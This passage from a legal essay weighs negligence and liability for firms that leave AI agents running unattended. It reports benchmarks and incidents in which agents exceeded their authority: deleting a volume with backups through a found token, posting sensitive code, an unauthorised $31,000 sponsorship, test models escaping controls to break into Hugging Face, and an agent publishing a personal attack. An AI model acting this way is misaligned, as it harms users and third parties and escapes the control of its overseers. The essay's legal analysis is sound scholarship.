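This compares the burden of the checks with the harm they prevent, rather than with Hand's full P × L, because checks seldom remove the whole risk.

On these figures, the firm would not have to watch the agent continuously, because doing so would cost $6,300 and prevent at most $2,000 of expected harm.

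A firm facing the smaller loss might still be negligent if it did nothing. A check on Saturday morning would cost $25. If it cut the chance of a $20,000 loss from 1% to 0.8%, it would prevent $40 of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. A claimant's lawyer would look for precautions like this, because the firm cannot defend skipping one by showing that a more expensive precaution was not worthwhile.

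Securing the agent before leaving it may be better value still. Suppose somebody spent half an hour, at a cost of $50, replacing the agent's credentials with narrower ones, and this cut the chance of loss from 1% to 0.3%. That would be worth doing at either size of loss. If the 12 checks could then lower the chance only from 0.3% to 0.2%, they would prevent just $200 of expected harm even with $200,000 at stake, and the firm could reasonably leave the agent unchecked over the weekend.

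### Why courts rarely have such numbers

The result depends on small differences in probability that nobody is likely to know. If the 12 checks cut the chance of a $200,000 loss by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.8, they would prevent only $200 of expected harm, and skipping them would be reasonable. Measuring the difference would take a lot of data. A firm that ran a thousand weekends with checks and a thousand without would expect only 2 losses with checks and 10 without. One agent would need about 19 years to run a thousand weekends, and its developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

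The other two quantities are also uncertain. The $300 covers the time spent checking but not the burden of being woken at 03:00 two nights in a row. Some losses, such as the exposure of a patient's medical records, have no obvious price. At trial, hindsight tends to make the accident look more likely than it was.

Juries usually receive a general instruction about reasonable care, and lawyers argue about the circumstances, much as Hand did. The lawyers would probably ask whether the agent was working on live data, whether it had done this kind of job before, and how easily somebody could have restricted it.

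Some scholars also object to the formula in principle. Gregory Keating, cited in Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), argues that people should avoid physically harming others as far as they reasonably can, even where a cost-benefit calculation would excuse them. That standard would not affect most coding agents, but it could matter a great deal for one of Abungu's hypothetical cases, in which an agent that controls household devices turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, setting fire to something nearby.

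### Could the operator have foreseen it?

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm. Abungu points out that the injured person will describe the risk broadly, while the defendant will describe the exact chain of events. In the PocketOS case, it was easy to foresee that an agent might do something nobody had authorised, but much harder to foresee that it would find a token in an unrelated file and use it to delete a volume that also held the backups.

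The October 2026 benchmark, in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, is good evidence for the broad description. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each task, it lists what counts as finishing the job and what counts as exceeding the user's permission. In one task, the user asked an agent to find the cause of a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent found the cause, but it also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

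The 19.2% comes from tests in which the researchers set out to tempt the agents and left out access controls that would have blocked the forbidden actions, so it is not the P in Hand's formula. Many of the oversteps were also harmless, such as reacting to the user's own proposed code change. In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% where it would not. An operator whose agent had narrow credentials and routine work could fairly say that it was much less likely to cause a loss.

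Two of the other results would make an operator's defence harder. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so an operator could not safely assume that only an attack would cause trouble. They also overstepped less often when they consulted the user before finishing the task (14.0%) than when they did not (21.6%). This is only an association, and agents may have asked more often in easier cases. But the benchmark's simulated user always replied, while an agent that asked a question at the weekend firm at 03:00 on a Sunday would get no answer.

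The choice of model also matters. *DEPUTYBENCH* (November 2026), a benchmark of company agents, measured how often agents without authority took a harmful action before gathering enough evidence to know whether it was allowed. This happened in 32.8% of the runs where agents lacked authority, but in only 7.2% and 9.7% of those runs for OpenAI's Astra and Sol models, largely because they nearly always checked the company's policy first. The test cases were deliberately difficult, but an operator who ran a much less careful model unattended to save a little money might still have trouble defending that choice as reasonable.

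#### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

Real incidents are likely to persuade a jury more than benchmarks. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models when they got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, but Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

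In a letter to OpenAI on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) complained that the company had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" environment was actually secure or isolated. OpenAI had also switched off the software that normally stops its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. If the complaint is right, the mistake resembles the failure at Nantes to test the hand brakes properly.

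A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because incidents like these have been published, a firm using agents "knows or ought to know" that they can take unauthorised and irreversible actions. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so the firm cannot use it as an excuse. This seems right as a general answer to a firm that claims total surprise.

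OpenAI's test does not settle every case, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability with some safeguards removed, while a firm that leaves an agent running over a weekend would be using a finished product on ordinary code. An operator may have had good reason to expect an occasional bad change to a database but no reason to expect an attack on a stranger's computer. A court should also judge the operator by what people knew when it left the agent running. A firm that did so in early 2025 had far fewer warnings than one that did so in December 2026.

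### Who might pay?

The person harmed could seek damages from the individual who started the agent, the firm that deployed it, or the developer. If the individual is an employee, the employer normally has to pay for negligence committed in the course of the job, so most claimants would sue the firm. A private user has no employer to pay instead. Claimants are more likely to sue the developer if the product had unsafe default settings or no reliable way to stop the agent.

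A court can also divide the loss. Conners, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug each bore a third of the damage from the sinking. If PocketOS had sued its hosting company, a court might have reduced any award because PocketOS had left the token where the agent could access it.

Yao would move much of the responsibility to developers. Someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, because the contractor decides how to do the work. Yao compares this with giving an agent only a goal. In the Davos case, the user asked for a speaking slot or some meetings and never agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship. Yao would therefore place most of the blame on whoever built or supplied an agent that could make such a commitment without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority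 to make contracts would share the blame.

The comparison with a human contractor has a serious weakness, because an agent can't pay damages or buy insurance. Users also have more control than the comparison suggests, because they choose which accounts the agent can reach, how long it runs and whether anyone checks on it. If the law excused users whenever an agent had chosen its own methods, they would have less reason to make those choices carefully.

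Another of Yao's cases shows why the operator's conduct matters. In February 2026, a coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software project's maintainer, who had rejected a change it proposed. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, and had not read the post before it went out. The operator, like the developer, could have required approval before publication.

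### A standard of care for developers

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that courts could use to judge developers. It has four requirements:

- the agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it;
- it must show how certain it is and where its information came from;
- it must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for example through permissions that need renewing or a limit on tool calls;
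- the developer or deploying firm must keep tamper-evident records.

One advantage is that a court could check whether a product has these features without understanding the model. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records were missing or selective, because the company that controls the records is often the one a claimant wants to sue.

The confirmation requirement is hardest to apply to the agents that run longest. If nobody is awake to confirm an action, the agent has to wait, and users who bought it to work overnight will want to switch the requirement off. Yao would treat switching it off as a reason to reduce a user's claim, but not as an excuse for the developer for everything that followed. Users who leave it on may approve requests without reading them, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Yao acknowledges this risk and calls for experiments.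 The standard is also of limited help to the weekend firm, because an operator can leave an agent alone for too long even if the product meets all four requirements.

### How much should a claimant have to foresee?

Abungu wants to make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Before a jury hears a negligence case, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Oregon courts largely presume that the defendant owed one. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start from the same presumption but may set it aside for policy reasons. In New York, a claimant may have to prove at this stage that the particular harm was foreseeable, so a judge can dismiss the case early.

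Abungu proposes that courts that follow New York's approach should accept, as a general category, that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended). The jury would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote. Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from their systems' unpredictability, because they chose to build systems that perform well but are hard to interpret.

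Dilan Esper and Keating make the powerful objection that if nobody could have foreseen a harm, making people pay for it will not lead them to take more precautions. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages of this kind of reform, and that developers might respond with more transparent designs. The reply is reasonable, but the proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers, so it would not help a customer who lost money because an operator left an agent unsupervised over the weekend.

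Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing law needs less change, because AI mostly resembles traditional products and courts have handled similar uncertainty before. In medical negligence cases, for example, it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. He recommends specific refinements, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Abungu objects that Herbosch and others show why unpredictability should not defeat a claim, but do not fully explain why courts should broaden their idea of foreseeable harm instead of narrowing it. Operators have to decide whether to leave an agent running without waiting for the courts, which refine the law one case at a time, often years after the event.

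### What if monitoring does not work?

Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well, because an agent's decisions may be too fast and too hard to interpret for ordinary oversight. If so, checks may prevent very little harm. Under the Hand formula, an operator could not be negligent for skipping a check that prevents no harm, even if it costs only $25.

Even if no check would have reduced the risk, the operator may still be negligent, because it could have waited. Suppose a run started on Friday has a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 loss, whatever checks are made, and waiting until Monday would cost the firm $500. Waiting would prevent $2,000 of expected harm, so it would be negligent to start the run on Friday.

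Kolt's argument applies much better to some kinds of monitoring than to others. A reviewer can see that an agent is changing the wrong records without understanding why it misread its instructions, and a bank can enforce a spending cap without interpreting the agent's behavior.

### Strict liability

Strict liability applies even to a careful operator, so nobody would need to estimate the burden of precautions (B) or the probability of harm (P), and a customer would not have to prove how a reasonable firm supervises its agents at weekends.

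Strict liability may change a firm's precautions less than one might expect. A firm facing a possible $20,000 loss would still skip the 12 checks, because they would cost $300 and save it only $160 in expected compensation. The customer would be compensated without the agent becoming any safer.

Strict liability could, however, change whether the firm runs the agent at all. If the weekend's work were worth only $150 to the firm, an expected liability of $200 would lead it to wait until Monday. Negligence law could in principle have the same effect, but courts more often ask how carefully somebody did something than whether it was worth doing.

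Blycha and colleagues regard strict liability for the deploying firm as an open question. They warn that the risk of such liability could discourage firms from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure it. Insurance may be getting easier to obtain, since Yao reports that insurers have begun to sell cover for AI liability, including to small businesses. The price and exclusions will matter, and insurers are as short of data as courts are.

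Existing strict liability rules would be hard to extend to unattended agents. The American rule on abnormally dangerous activities generally applies to uncommon activities that pose a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Storing explosives can qualify, but having an agent edit a database overnight almost certainly does not. Yao would instead impose strict product liability on the developer when an agent replaces the user's goal with one of its own that nothing in the user's instructions explains. A court would then have to decide whether the agent had changed its goal or had only chosen a bad way to pursue the user's, and that could be as hard to prove as negligence.

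*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) goes further by proposing strict criminal liability for users when an agent's crime results from a risk that is common knowledge. Criminal punishment without fault is much harsher than an order to pay compensation. It is also unclear when a risk becomes common knowledge, especially for private users who don't follow news about AI.

### Court cases so far

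Courts and tribunals have rejected some attempts to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal treated the error as negligent misrepresentation, for which claimants can recover purely financial losses. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that a company supplying AI screening tools had acted as the employers' agent. Neither case addressed how long someone may leave an AI agent running alone.

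California's case against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, comes closer. Bonta accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

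California alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The state also alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

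OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". That would be a weak defence to negligence, for the same reason that the tug owner could not rely on other companies' lack of radios, though it may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's choice of defendant.

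The state, however, is suing under California's law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance (interference with rights that a community shares), not for negligence. It wants court orders to end the practices, repayment of money wrongly obtained, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A judge could therefore decide the case without saying how much supervision a reasonable operator must provide. Even a ruling on that point would concern a developer testing dangerous models with some of their protections removed, and the weekend firm could argue that its run carried far less risk.
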